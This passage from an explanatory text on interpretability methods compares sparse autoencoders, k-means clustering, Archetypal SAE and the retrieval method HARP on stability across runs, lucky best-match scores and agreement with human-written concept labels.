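Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much rarer than others, four types of SAE captured about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones, as the variance formula would predict.

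### Running the method again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. To compare two runs, they matched features one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder's vectors and the dictionary's directions. A feature counted as shared if both comparisons gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

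Two runs of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 entries on a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two runs of an SAE with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one run appeared in none of the others.

Features that appeared in only one run tended to be harder to explain, but many were coherent. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other run, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Someone with only the second SAE would not know that a feature for country names was possible. Each run misses coherent features that another run finds, so the comparison is evidence about coverage as well as stability.

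SAEs trained with a penalty on how strongly their features are active agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs. Longer training also increased agreement, while SAEs with larger dictionaries agreed less. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

A later paper, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the disagreement between runs is less serious than it looks. It found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features individually have little effect and mostly respond to rare words or spellings. In a synthetic model, different runs found the same subspace but divided it into different directions. For example, one run might describe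 a plane with directions at 0° and 90°, and another might describe the same plane with directions at 45° and 135°. No direction in the first run would then have a similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the second.

Clusters can also vary between runs, as Rumbelow's regions did when the order of the text changed. A researcher can match k-means centroids from two runs in the same way and give more weight to those that appear in both.

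### Using clusters to stabilise a dictionary

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used k-means to make SAEs more stable. They first reduced the activations of an image collection to 32,000 centroids. They then required each direction in the SAE's dictionary to be a weighted average of these centroids plus a small correction:

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + correction

The c's are the centroids, which stay fixed, and the w's are nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights and the correction. These constraints keep the directions close to real activations, whereas an ordinary SAE can place them anywhere.

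The table compares dictionaries of 2,000 entries on DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between optimally paired entries over four runs.

| Method | Agreement between runs | Variance captured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5 |
| SAE with a penalty | 0.710 | 83.9 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4 |
| Archetypal SAE, with correction | 0.927 | 89.3 |

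Tying the directions to centroids raised agreement between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss of fit. However, some of that agreement may come from the starting point, because the published pseudocode starts each direction at a particular centroid. Two runs that use the same list of centroids therefore begin with the same dictionary.

A method can be stable without finding any concepts. For example, a method that always returned the network's individual neurons would produce the same dictionary on every run. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence for a dictionary, although instability is a reason to doubt it.

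### Picking the best match for a known concept

To test a dictionary against human labels, researchers usually find the entry that best detects each labelled concept. With thousands of entries, the best one can score well by luck. Suppose a researcher has 40 texts, half of which mention a place, and a set of detectors that answer "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. The table shows the typical score of the best detector.

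| Number of coin-tossing detectors | Best score on the 40 texts | Expected score of that detector on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (50%) | 50% |
| 100 | 28 (70%) | 50% |
| 10,000 | 32 (80%) | 50% |

Researchers can keep lucky selection from inflating a score by picking the entry on one set of texts and reporting its score on another. AxBench does this, so the scores for Rumbelow's regions are not inflated in this way.

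Testing on new texts corrects for lucky matches, but an arbitrary direction can also carry a little real information about a concept. The best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the direction of any given concept. If the concept moves activations by 20 standard deviations of the noise, and the noise is equal in every direction, then texts with and without the concept differ by about 1.8 standard deviations along the best random direction. This gives an AUROC of about 0.90, even on new texts. A fair comparison therefore needs a random dictionary of the same size as the one being tested.

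Even if an entry passes this comparison, nobody may have been able to find it without the labels. Suppose an entry is active for 95% of texts that mention volcanoes and 5% of texts that don't. It classifies 95% of texts correctly on a test set with equal numbers of each. But if only 100 texts in a collection of 100,000 mention volcanoes, it is active for 95 of those and for 4,995 others. Someone who reads a random sample of the texts that activate it will find volcanoes in about 2% of them, and will probably call it something else.

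Zhang and colleagues illustrate this mismatch with their unit for tigers and cars. Detection, the weakest of their three standards for learning a concept, requires only that a unit be active for essentially every example of the concept. A unit that is always active therefore meets this standard for every concept.

Fel and colleagues compared k-means with other methods on images with known contents. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects, and gave every method as many dictionary entries as there were objects. For each object, they took the entry and threshold that best predicted whether it was present. With DINOv2, average accuracy was 0.77 for k-means, 0.81 for a TopK SAE and 0.94 for the archetypal SAE with correction.

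k-means may have scored little better than a detector that always outputs "absent". If the objects are equally common, such a detector is right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% of the time with 20. The test is hard for k-means because every collage contains four concepts.

### Comparing discoveries with what people wrote

A stricter test is to generate concept names with the method first and compare them with human labels afterwards. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ran this test in *Retrieval is Enough*, using 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress (BILLS) and 200 short Wikipedia passages (WIKI) for which people had already written down the main concepts. They averaged Gemma-2-9B's activations over each text and used each method to name five concepts from that average.

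Their own method, HARP, needs no training. It stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, along with the surrounding text, and gives a language model tools for searching them:

1. Find the stored activations closest to the target.
2. Read their texts and propose a concept that they share.
3. Average the activations that fit the concept to get a direction.
4. Remove that direction from the target, and search again with what is left.

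The first three steps build a small cluster around a single activation. The last step resembles matching pursuit and lets HARP find several concepts where ordinary clustering would assign only one.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an SAE and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. GPT-5-mini, another language model, judged how many of the human-written concepts each five-item list covered and how important each item was. HARP scored highest on both measures for both collections, and did so again when the judge compared the lists with the passages themselves. The researchers reported that HARP improved coverage by 1.6 to 1.9 times. Of the oracle's answers, 24% on BILLS and 31% on WIKI were judged near-duplicates, compared with less than about 10% for the other two methods.

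Some of HARP's advantage came from choices outside the search. Its stored texts originally included little legal writing, and nothing close to the subjects of the bills. It did well on BILLS only after the researchers added legal documents. The added documents did not overlap with the test passages, but the SAE and the oracle got no such addition. HARP's language model could also write a description to suit each passage, while the SAE had to rely on existing descriptions of its features, which were often vague.

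The comparison shows that grouping nearby activations can recover concepts that people wrote down independently, if the collection contains similar material. Averaging over a whole passage favours its general subject, so the result is weaker evidence about concepts that appear in only a few words. The comparison also didn't include k-means, so it can't show whether a fixed set of clusters would have done as well.

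The table shows which of the four standards each check tests.

| Check | Coherence | Match | Use | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder and decoy tests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random network | Yes | No | No | No |
| Partly random dictionary | Yes | Yes | Yes, by editing | Partly, by variance captured |
| Repeated runs | No | No | No | Partly, by showing what one run misses |
| Best match, scored on new examples | No | Yes | No | No |
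| Comparison with human-written concepts | No | Yes | No | Only for the concepts people listed |
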